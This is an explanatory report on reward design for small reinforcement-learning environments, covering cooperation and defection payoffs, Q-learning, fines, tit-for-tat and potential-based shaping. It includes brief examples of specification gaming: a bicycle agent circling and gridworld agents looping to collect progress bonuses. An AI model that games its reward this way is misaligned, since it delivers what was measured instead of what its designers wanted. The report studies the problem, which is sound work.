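# Reward design in small reinforcement-learning environments: how rewards for cooperating and defecting shape the learned policy

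## Rewards, policies and the choice between cooperating and defecting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it a high total reward. A designer writes the reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. When an environment has only a few situations and actions, the reward function fits on one line, and a person can work out by hand which behaviour it favours. In many of these small environments, the agent can either cooperate with a partner or defect, which means taking an advantage at the partner's expense. The designer must then find rewards that make the agent cooperate.

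### An environment with two actions

Suppose an agent plays repeated rounds and in each one either cooperates (C) or defects (D). An agent that cooperated in the last round is in good standing, and one that defected is in bad standing. In good standing, the agent gets a reward of 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. In bad standing, it gets 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Defecting instead of cooperating therefore always raises the current round's reward by 1 and lowers the next round's reward by 2, whichever action the agent takes in that next round.

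Good and bad standing are the states of this environment, and the payments are its rewards. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, for example "cooperate in good standing, defect in bad standing". To compare policies the designer needs a total over time. That total is the return, the sum of future rewards with each one multiplied by the discount factor, gamma (γ), once for every step of delay:

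G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Gamma (γ) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also interprets it as assuming that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, so a gamma of 0.9 describes a game that lasts about ten rounds on average. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible return under the reward as written.

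With γ = 0.9 and a start in good standing, an agent that always cooperates has a return of 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. An agent that always defects gets 4 in the first round and 2 in every later round, for a return of 22. With γ = 0.2, the returns are 3.75 and 4.5, so defecting has the higher return even though the rewards are the same. Defecting once gains 1 now and loses 2γ in discounted reward from the next round, so cooperating is optimal if 2γ > 1. If the designer adds a bonus b for every cooperative move, the condition becomes b + 2γ > 1. The bonus must therefore be above 1 when γ = 0, and none is needed when γ = 0.9.

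Murphy explains that dynamic programming finds the optimal policy whenever the states and actions fit in a table and the designer knows the rules of the environment. For each state s and action a, it computes Q*(s, a), the return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. With gamma at 0.9, Q* in good standing is 30 for cooperating and 29.2 for defecting, and in bad standing it is 28 for cooperating and 27.2 for defecting. A single defection therefore lowers the return by 0.8 in either state.

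### Q-learning and exploration

A learning agent does not know the rules and has to estimate these values from experience. The learned policy, the one the algorithm actually ends with, need not be optimal. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for small environments, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state and action, and after each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

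Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

Suppose that partway through training the entry for defecting in good standing is 19, and the larger of the two entries for bad standing is 17. If the agent defects while in good standing, it receives 4 and falls into bad standing, so the new estimate is 4 + 0.9 × 17 = 19.3. The old entry is 0.3 below this estimate, and with α = 0.1 it rises by a tenth of the difference, to 19.03. Many such updates bring the table to the exact values above, provided that the agent keeps trying both actions in both states.

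Early in training, the table can instead favor defecting. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) start every entry at 0, with α at 0.01 and γ at 0.9. In the environment above, those settings would raise the entry for a first defection in good standing to 0.04, but the entry for a first cooperation only to 0.03. The disadvantage of bad standing enters the table later, through the maximum term, once the entries for the two states have diverged.

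An agent that always took the action with the higher entry might therefore settle on defecting before learning how much reward steady cooperation brings. A common remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with probability epsilon (ε) and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives the resulting probabilities for any number of actions. With two actions and an epsilon of 0.1, the agent takes the action with the higher entry 95% of the time.

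Researchers differ on whether to lower epsilon during training. Tennant and colleagues lower it steadily from 1 to 0, so that the final policy contains no random moves. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, hold it constant, reasoning that algorithms in real use will probably keep exploring to adapt. The amount of exploration can determine what agents learn even when the rewards give them no incentive to defect. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (2026) reports trials with two Q-learners in a harmony game, in which cooperating pays more whatever the other player does. When epsilon started at 1, the agents almost always learned to cooperate in every state. When it started at 0.02, the learned strategy depended on the Q-table's initial values.

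Policy-gradient methods represent the policy directly as adjustable action probabilities instead of deriving it from a table of values. After each batch of play, they raise the probability of the actions that led to higher returns.

### Greed, fear and three games

In the environment of good and bad standing, the agent's own record determined the payoff of each action, whereas in a social dilemma the payoff depends on what a partner does at the same moment. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses the usual letters for the four payoffs of a symmetric two-player game. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff.

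The game is a social dilemma if mutual cooperation gives a higher reward than mutual defection (R > P), than cooperating with a defector (R > S), and than taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S), and if players still have a motive to defect, which may be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures greed as T − R and fear as P − S.

Tennant and colleagues train their agents on three games that cover the possible combinations. In each pair of numbers, the first is the agent's payoff and the second is its partner's.

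| Game | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, partner defects | Agent defects, partner cooperates | Both defect | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5, 5 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | −1 | 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both greed and fear. The Volunteer's Dilemma, often called Chicken, involves only greed. Each player would like the other to volunteer, but if neither does, both get the lowest payoff in the game. The Stag Hunt involves only fear. Two hunters who trust each other catch a stag, but a hunter who doubts the other goes after a hare. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) uses the same two motives to classify games in which payoffs differ between players.

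In a single round against a partner who cooperates with probability p, defecting gives the agent p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S) more reward on average than cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this difference is 1 for every p. In the Volunteer's Dilemma it is 2p − 1, so defecting is better only if the partner cooperates more than half the time. In the Stag Hunt it is 1 − 2p, so defecting is better only if the partner cooperates less than half the time.

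A bonus for every cooperative move raises both R and S, which lowers greed and fear by the same amount. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any bonus above 1 makes cooperating the better action whatever the partner does. A bonus for mutual cooperation alone raises only R. Adding 2 to R turns the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table into exactly the Stag Hunt shown there. This removes greed but not fear, so an agent that expects its partner to defect still does better by defecting.

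### Repeated play and tit-for-tat

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before. The learning environment usually represents this by taking the last pair of moves as the state, which gives four states: CC, CD, DC and DD. Each state allows two actions, so the Q-table has eight entries, and Meylahn and Schäfer count 16 policies that fix one action for each state.

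Meylahn and Schäfer also distinguish the parameters of the environment (the payoffs T, R, P and S) from those of the algorithm (the learning rate, the exploration rate and the discount factor). *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) instead lists the discount factor as part of the task, along with the reward function. This difference matters for any claim that the rewards determine the policy, because in the environment of good and bad standing, changing the discount factor was enough to switch the optimal policy from defecting to cooperating.

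A partner with a fixed rule is the easiest to analyse. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) notes that early work on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma found this simple strategy surprisingly effective. Tennant and colleagues use it as one of their fixed opponents. If the agent cooperated in the last round, its partner now cooperates and the agent can earn 3 or 4; if it defected, its partner defects and it can earn 1 or 2. These are the same rewards as for good and bad standing, so cooperating in every state is optimal against tit-for-tat if gamma exceeds one half.

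A partner that is also learning makes the outcome much harder to predict. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes two difficulties. First, the partner keeps updating its policy, so the agent's environment changes while the agent is still estimating it. Second, the game has many Nash equilibria, combinations of policies at which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, and so are two who play tit-for-tat. Both players get higher returns with tit-for-tat, 30 each rather than 20 for the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table with a gamma of 0.9.

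In an experiment in *Kant-Q* (2026), independent Q-learners played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the last pair of moves as the state and gamma set to 0.9. They learned always to defect, which is the worse of these outcomes. When each learner received the average of the players' payoffs instead of its own, they learned to cooperate. With the payoffs in the table, defecting on a cooperator lowers the average from 3 to 2.5, and defecting on a defector lowers it from 2.5 to 2, so neither greed nor fear gives a learner a reason to defect.

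The ordinary learners defected partly because of the payoffs and partly because epsilon was 0.5 throughout. When a tit-for-tat player picks half its moves at random, only the other half depend on its partner's last move. With the payoffs in the table, defecting against such a player therefore reduces the expected discounted reward from the next round by γ instead of 2γ. When γ is 0.9, this loss is smaller than the immediate gain of 1, so defecting is the better reply even to a partner who is trying to reciprocate.

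### Two senses of "shaping", and two kinds of reward

Writers use more than one name for changes to a reward function. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, first divide reward design into reward engineering, which creates the reward function, and reward shaping, which modifies it to improve learning without changing the optimal policy. They later call "reward shaping" the most common name for all of these methods.

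In the narrow sense, "shaping" means potential-based shaping, which adds to the reward function in ways that Ng, Harada and Russell showed preserve the optimal policy in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Adamczyk and colleagues note that the word is also used more broadly, but they use it only in this narrow sense. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same distinction and says that its own bonuses are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

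Reward design means choosing the whole reward function, and it can change which policy is optimal. Reward shaping in the strict sense is narrower and adds rewards only to speed up learning. A bonus that turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt is reward design, and a designer who treats it as strict reward shaping will wrongly expect it to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

Designers also need to distinguish the proxy reward, on which the agent trains, from the true reward, which measures what they want. If a designer wants a footballer to score goals but rewards every touch of the ball, touches are the proxy reward and goals are the true reward. A player who stands still and keeps tapping the ball then earns a high proxy reward without scoring. Reward misspecification is the fault in the written reward, whose optimal policy is not the one the designer wanted. The player's behaviour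 is called specification gaming or reward hacking, which also has a formal definition based on policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

### Five views

Researchers disagree about how far a few hand-written rewards determine what an agent learns. Some hold that the rewards fully determine the policy, so anyone who can solve the environment can predict the behaviour. Those who follow Ng, Harada and Russell start from a reward that already expresses the task, and hold that any addition should speed up learning without changing the best policy. Researchers who study learning dynamics argue that the learning process, including exploration, starting values and the partner's own learning, matters as much as the payoffs. Tennant and colleagues hold that hand-set rewards can teach a norm of cooperation through an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own norm or preference,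 with or without using the game's payoffs. Critics consider a few hand-written constants a risky substitute for what the designer wants, because an agent can maximise the reward in ways nobody intended.

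## The view that the written rewards settle the policy

A small environment has a finite number of fixed policies, so a designer who knows its rules, including the partner's, can compute the return of each and pick the highest. There are 16 such policies when the state is the last pair of moves. Meylahn and Schäfer note that the best reply to a fixed opponent is unique for almost all values of the payoffs, the discount factor and the exploration rate. If this view is right, the designer can predict the learned behaviour without training and find the exact value of each constant at which the behaviour switches.

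The switching points are easy to find because a policy's return is the sum of each reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy collects it. In the environment of good and bad standing, with γ = 0.9, an agent that always defects collects the 4 once and the 2 nine times, which gives 22. An agent that always cooperates collects the 3 ten times, which gives 30. With γ = 0.2, constant defection returns 4.5 and constant cooperation returns 3.75. A fine f for every defection lowers the return from constant defection to 4.5 − 1.25f and leaves the return from constant cooperation unchanged, so the behaviour switches at f = 0.6 (own arithmetic). Each policy's return is a straight line when plotted against f, so the optimal policy can change only where two lines cross.

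*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) works in the opposite direction, from the policy to the rewards. The designer lists the acceptable policies. An algorithm computes the discounted frequency with which each of them takes each action in each state, and does the same for every neighbour, meaning a policy outside the list that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, to look for rewards under which all the acceptable policies tie and every neighbour does worse. The algorithm only needs to check neighbours because, if a more distant policy did better, a series of single-state improvements would lead to it from the list, and the first step off the list would be a neighbour that did better.

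The algorithm finds suitable rewards if they exist and otherwise reports that there are none. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, provided the rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard when the rewards must come from a finite list of values, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Finding suitable rewards may therefore be harder for a designer who allows only zeros and ones than for one who allows any value.

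Abel and colleagues tried the method on a textbook four-by-three gridworld with a goal, a fire and a 0.35 probability that the agent slips sideways. Two policies counted as acceptable, both extremely cautious near the fire. Q-learning with the computed rewards quickly learned one of them. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended slightly short of a match on average over 50 runs. Abel and colleagues attribute the gap to the usual rewards, which make other policies optimal. This is good evidence for the view, though it comes from one gridworld with a single learner and no partner. The paper also covers only what the rewards make optimal, and leaves their effect on how learning proceeds to later work.

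### A fine on every defection

In a matrix game, a fine f on every defection lowers T and P by f. This reduces both greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) by f, as does an equal bonus for every cooperative move. If f exceeds the original values of both, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is better whatever the partner does.

A large enough fine removes greed and fear at the same time if they are equal. If they differ, a rising fine removes the smaller one first, and the game becomes a different dilemma until the fine is large enough to remove the other. The table shows the calculation for two Prisoner's Dilemmas (own arithmetic).

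| Original T, R, P, S | Fine | T, R, P, S after the fine | Greed | Fear | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 3.5, 3, −0.5, 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Volunteer's Dilemma |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5, 3, −1.5, 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Cooperation dominant |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 0 | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1.5 | 2.5, 3, 0.5, 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Stag Hunt |
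| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 2.5 | 1.5, 3, −0.5, 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | Cooperation dominant |

Any fine for defecting between 1 and 2 turns the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 into a Volunteer's Dilemma and the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2, 0 into a Stag Hunt. With a fine of 1.5, an agent in the Volunteer's Dilemma does better by defecting if its partner cooperates more than half the time, and by cooperating if its partner cooperates less than half the time. In the Stag Hunt, the reverse is true.

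If the partner cooperates with probability p, the fine has to exceed p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S). This threshold is 1 + p with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and 2 − p with payoffs 4, 3, 2, 0 (own arithmetic). A designer who knows p can set the fine just above the threshold. If p is unknown, a fine above 2 is enough in both games.

Between 1 and 2, however, the rewards settle the policy only if the partner's policy counts as part of the environment. Two learners facing the Stag Hunt in the table can both end up cooperating or both end up defecting. In either case, neither could gain by changing alone, so the payoffs do not determine which outcome they reach.

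*Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024) reports a similar result in a larger group, a simulated population of Q-learners in which punishing others lowers the punisher's own reward. When this loss was large, almost none of the learners cooperated until the punishment reached a critical strength, at which point cooperation jumped to a high level. Around that point, there was a range of strengths at which either outcome was possible depending on the initial conditions, so the punishment alone did not determine the outcome there.

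### Incentives paid by another agent

The fine or bonus can come from other agents instead of the designer. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), each agent learns both a policy and an incentive function that sets how much reward it gives the others for each of their actions.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T, R, P and S at 0, −1, −2 and −3, greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are both 1. If a player receives an additional c for cooperating and d for defecting, cooperation is therefore dominant when c − d > 1, the same threshold as for a fine alone. Only the difference between c and d matters, so a reward for cooperating, a fine for defecting or a mixture of the two would work equally well.

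The condition also governs how the agents learn. In Yang and colleagues' proof, a learner changes its probability of cooperating by a step proportional to c − d − 1. This step does not depend on the partner's behaviour, but only because greed equals fear. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the step would be proportional to c − d − (1 + p), where p is the partner's probability of cooperating (own arithmetic). A net incentive (c − d) of 1.5 would then make a learner cooperate more while the partner mostly defected, and less once the partner mostly cooperated.

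The paying agent gains 2 whenever the other player cooperates instead of defecting, so its updates keep raising c and lowering d until c − d exceeds 1. Yang and colleagues conclude that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation. Their proof covers a game without memory, assumes exact gradients and leaves out the cost of paying. They also gave that cost a weight of zero in their experiment on this game.

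The experiment allowed incentives between 0 and 3 and used 20 independent runs. Two agents that could give incentives ended close to mutual cooperation, with a total reward near −2. When Yang and colleagues paired one such agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the ordinary learner cooperated and the other agent defected, for a total near −3. The threshold explains why only the ordinary learner cooperated. It received an incentive for cooperating but could not give one in return, so the other agent's greed and fear stayed at 1 and that agent kept defecting.

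The results are less consistent in another of the paper's games, the Escape Room. An agent receives a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but in the two-player version the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever, which reduces that agent's reward by 1. Any reward above 1 from its partner therefore makes pulling the lever worthwhile. Yang and colleagues gave ordinary policy-gradient learners an extra action that rewarded a partner, and tried rewards of 2, 1.5 and 1.1, all large enough. These learners solved the game in some runs and failed in others.

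Yang and colleagues explain that the partner changes its behaviour only after many updates, in later episodes, whereas the payer's learning rule counts rewards within one episode. Their own agents, which take the partner's learning into account, came close to the best possible total of 9. A defender of the view could reply that paying is a pure loss within a single episode, so the rewards as written never favoured it. That seems right, but it means a designer can know the threshold for the recipient without knowing whether any agent will learn to pay it.

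### Tit-for-tat and the discount factor

In repeated play, the partner's future behaviour can do part of the work of a fine. Tit-for-tat copies the agent's last move, so an agent facing it loses nothing by choosing its action from the partner's coming move alone. Starting from the partner's opening cooperation, a policy of this kind can lead to only three courses of play. The agent cooperates for ever, defects for ever, or alternates, defecting on a cooperating partner and then cooperating while the partner retaliates. The returns are:

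Constant cooperation: R / (1 − γ)

Constant defection: T + γP / (1 − γ)

Alternation: (T + γS) / (1 − γ²)

Constant cooperation does at least as well as constant defection when γ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), and at least as well as alternation when γ ≥ (T − R) / (R − S). It is optimal when γ meets both thresholds. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3, so γ must be at least 2/3.

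A fine on defection lowers T and P by the same amount, so it reduces T − R but leaves T − P unchanged. The smallest sufficient fine is therefore (T − R) − γ × min(T − P, R − S), or zero if that is negative. For T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the formula gives 2 − 3γ. The derivation and the table are this report's own calculations.

| γ | Constant cooperation | Constant defection | Alternation | Smallest fine that makes cooperation optimal |
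|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.81 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.32 | 0 |

At γ = 0.5 a fine of 0.5 is enough, although cooperation and alternation then tie. Making cooperation dominant in a single round requires a fine above 2, so a designer who used the one-round rule here would set a fine more than four times as large as necessary. The row for γ = 0.6 shows why the comparison should include alternation. Comparing only constant cooperation with constant defection would suggest that the agent needs no fine, but without one it earns more by defecting every other round.

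The fine needed to sustain cooperation depends on the partner's rule. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) gives the thresholds on γ for two more rules. Grim cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round, and the best reply is to keep cooperating if γ exceeds (T − R) / (T − P). Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after any round in which both players made the same move and defects otherwise. Against it, γ must exceed (T − R) / (R − P), which equals 1 with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, so without a fine constant defection always earns more reward. At γ = 0.5, the fine has to exceed 0 against Grim; 0.5 against tit-for-tat; 0.67 against win-stay, lose-shift; 1 against a constant defector; and 2 against a constant cooperator (own arithmetic).

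A designer who does not know the partner can set a fine above 2, which works against all five partners. Such a reward does not always exist. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a reward that expresses it in each of several environments but no single reward that expresses it in all of them.

The starting point can also matter. With payoffs 4, 3, 2, 0 and γ = 0.6, constant cooperation from the first round against tit-for-tat yields 7.5, constant defection 7 and alternation 6.25. But if the agent has just defected, perhaps by a random exploratory move, the partner will defect next. Going back to cooperation then means one round at S and yields 0 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5, while continuing to defect yields 2 / 0.4 = 5. The optimal policy thus cooperates with a cooperating partner but never returns to cooperation after a slip. In this example, greed determines whether the agent leaves mutual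 cooperation, and fear determines whether it comes back. A fine slightly above 0.2 per defection makes it optimal to go back (own arithmetic).

How a policy behaves after a slip also explains an apparent conflict over tit-for-tat. If γ is high enough, neither of two tit-for-tat players can raise its return from the first round by switching policies. Yet Meylahn and Schäfer list only three policies that two players can share in equilibrium: always defect, Grim, and win-stay, lose-shift. Their players never stop exploring, so they eventually reach every state, and an equilibrium policy has to be the best reply in each. Tit-for-tat is not the best reply when a tit-for-tat partner defects by accident on an agent that cooperated. The partner will copy that cooperation in the next round, so the agent does best to cooperate again, but tit-for-tat makes it retaliate.

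Evolutionary game theorists have also disagreed about tit-for-tat. Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, start from conflicting claims, including Axelrod and Hamilton's well-known conclusion that tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable. This means roughly that rare alternatives cannot displace it once it is common.

### Scaling the rewards and adding a constant

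Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. Meylahn and Schäfer multiply all payoffs by one minus the discount factor, which keeps every Q-value between S and T. With γ = 0.9, a return of 30 becomes 3. But the multiplication has to cover all the rewards. A designer who multiplies the four payoffs by ten and leaves the fine at 0.5 has in effect cut the fine to 0.05.

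Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged when a game has a fixed number of rounds, because every policy's total changes by the same amount. Yang and colleagues use payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, which are 4, 3, 2 and 1 with 4 subtracted from each. Their episodes always last five rounds, so the subtraction does not affect how the policies rank.

Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step can change the best policy when the agent can affect how long the episode lasts. Suppose a gridworld has one exit a single step away, worth 1, and another four steps away, worth 5. Without discounting, the agent should take the far exit. If the designer subtracts 1.5 from the reward at every step, the near exit yields 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the far exit yields 5 − 6 = −1, so the agent should take the near one. The near exit is better whenever the penalty per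 step exceeds 4/3 (own arithmetic).

Adding a positive constant can have the opposite effect and keep the agent from leaving at all. If γ is 0.9 and the designer adds 1 to the reward at every step, taking the far exit is worth about 7.1, but wandering forever is worth 10.

Subtracting a constant from every reward can turn a cooperator into a defector. Suppose an agent receives 3 per round for cooperating and 4 for defecting, its partner leaves for good after the first defection, and γ = 0.9. Cooperating returns 30 and defecting returns 4. If 4 is subtracted from every reward, cooperating returns −10, because each round now gives −1, and defecting returns 0, because it ends the game (own arithmetic).

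This also limits when a designer can swap a bonus for a fine. A bonus of b for every cooperative move is the same as a fine of b for every defection plus a reward of b in every round. If the number of rounds is fixed, the bonus and the fine are interchangeable. But if the agent can end the game early or prolong it, the bonus gives it a reason to keep playing, while the fine may give it a reason to quit.

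### Behaviours that no constants can single out

Rewards can produce a behaviour only if it is one of the agent's available policies. In every case so far the behaviour the designer wanted was available, and the designer only had to find the right rewards. But if the state omits the last move, an agent in a repeated dilemma has only one state, and its whole policy is a single probability of cooperating. No fine or bonus can then produce the policy "cooperate if the partner cooperated last time". *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) treats the design of the state as critical when researchers use reinforcement learning to model cooperation.

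Once the state includes the last pair of moves, an agent can play tit-for-tat, and a reward can make it the only optimal policy. The designer can give a reward of 0 for copying the partner's last move and −1 for doing anything else. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses this construction to prove a general rule about Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. A Markov reward can make all the policies in a set optimal, and no others, if and only if the set can be defined by listing the allowed actions separately for each state.

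The four payoffs T, R, P and S give a designer less control than a full Markov reward because they do not depend on what happened in the previous round. As long as T > R > P > S, no choice of payoffs makes tit-for-tat one of the equilibria that Meylahn and Schäfer list.

The rule also excludes any policy that has to be random. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no Markov reward can make the only optimal policy. Similarly, in the Volunteer's Dilemma produced by a fine of 1.5, cooperating and defecting both earn 1.5 on average if the partner cooperates half the time. Cooperating half the time is therefore optimal, but so is every other mixture (own arithmetic).

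The smallest example that Abel and colleagues give has two states and two actions. The designer accepts exactly two policies, those that take a different action in each state. For example, suppose an agent meets partner A and then partner B, and the designer wants it to cooperate with exactly one of them but does not mind which. Cooperating with A and B returns a and b respectively, and defecting on them returns a′ and b′. The acceptable policies then return a + b′ and a′ + b, and the unacceptable ones return a + b and a′ + b′. Both pairs add up to a + b + a′ + b′, so the acceptable policies cannot both return more than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are (own derivation). Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor, or how the states follow one another, does not help.

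They find that such failures also occur outside contrived cases. In small random environments, most with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and tested whether any reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and these failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

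Relaxing the requirement helps in some cases. Suppose the designer would accept cooperation with either partner or with both. No reward gives all three policies the same, highest return and constant defection a lower one. But if the three policies may have different returns, as long as each beats constant defection, a reward of 1 for each cooperative move is enough. If the designer wants cooperation with exactly one partner, no reward meets even this looser requirement.

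These results are a smaller problem for a designer who wants one definite behaviour. Markov rewards cannot always express indifference between several alternatives, but they can easily express a preference for cooperating with A and defecting on B. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) restates one exception from Abel and colleagues. If two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, they have the same return under every reward. Constant cooperation and tit-for-tat are such a pair when the partner never defects, so a designer who trains with that partner cannot reward the willingness to retaliate.

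A richer state can remove some of these limits. Another task that no reward can express is "always move in the same direction" in a gridworld whose state is only the agent's position. If the state also records the last direction, a penalty for every change of direction expresses the task. Similarly, if the state at the meeting with B includes what the agent did with A, a penalty for repeating that action makes the agent cooperate with exactly one of them, but leaves open which. Abel and colleagues do not pursue this remedy because they assume that the designer receives the environment with its states already fixed.

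## The view that added rewards should speed learning and leave the best policy unchanged

An agent learns only from rewards it has received, so it can learn nothing even when the reward function makes the right policy optimal. Suppose the only reward comes after ten correct moves in a row, each a choice between two actions, and any wrong move sends the agent back to the start. Random play then succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts (own arithmetic). Until the first success, every update leaves a Q-table of zeros unchanged. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, notes that when Q-table entries start below their true values, the time a learner needs to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

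Rewarding the agent for progress is an obvious remedy, but the bonus most designers would try first can change which policy is best.

### The circling bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first reward function included a bonus for progress towards the goal but no matching penalty for losing ground. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

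Toryn Klassen's lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate the problem with a row of four positions and a goal beyond the last one. Every ordinary step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal makes the reward 2 for a step forward and leaves it at −1 for a step back. Going forward and back therefore gains 1 each time, and an agent that keeps repeating this can eventually collect more reward than it would get for reaching the goal.

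Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus of this kind in two 9×9 gridworlds. The bonus rewarded the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for increasing it. They calculated that stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever is worth about as much as reaching the goal. None of their 20 runs learned the task, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every test episode.

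A designer can stop the accumulation by rewarding each milestone only once. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that even a one-time bonus can change which route the agent prefers.

### A score that the next step takes back

Ng, Harada and Russell give every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and add the discounted change in score to the reward for each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

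Here γ must be the discount factor the agent uses for its return. With scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions in Klassen's example, a step forward still yields 2, but a step back now yields −4. Going forward and back therefore yields a total of −2, the same as without any bonus.

The proof that this works in general takes a few lines. Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

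[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every score in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the interaction never ends and the scores stay bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence that term, because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same and near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

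Single steps around a loop can earn a positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total return by looping to collect these rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward at all.

Ng, Harada and Russell also prove the converse, that any other way of adding rewards to transitions, except multiplying the original reward by a positive number, changes the optimal policy in some environment. It need not change the policy in the environment the designer is using. For example, a bonus for cooperating is harmless when γ is high enough to make cooperation optimal anyway. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the original result by characterising all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. A designer who can solve the environment may therefore use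 a wider range of bonuses safely. The converse matters most to designers who cannot solve the environment, who are also the most likely to need shaping.

### Why shaping cannot make a defector cooperate

In the environment of good and bad standing, the state is the agent's own last move. Good standing has a score of k and bad standing has a score of 0. A cooperative move leads to good standing, so it earns an extra γk. The next step starts from good standing, so it loses k whatever the agent does. Discounted by one step, that loss is γk, so cooperating changes the total added reward by γk − γk = 0.

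A flat bonus is never taken back. The table compares the two for γ = 0.2, a score of k = 10 and a flat bonus of 2. The returns are my own calculations and assume a start in good standing.

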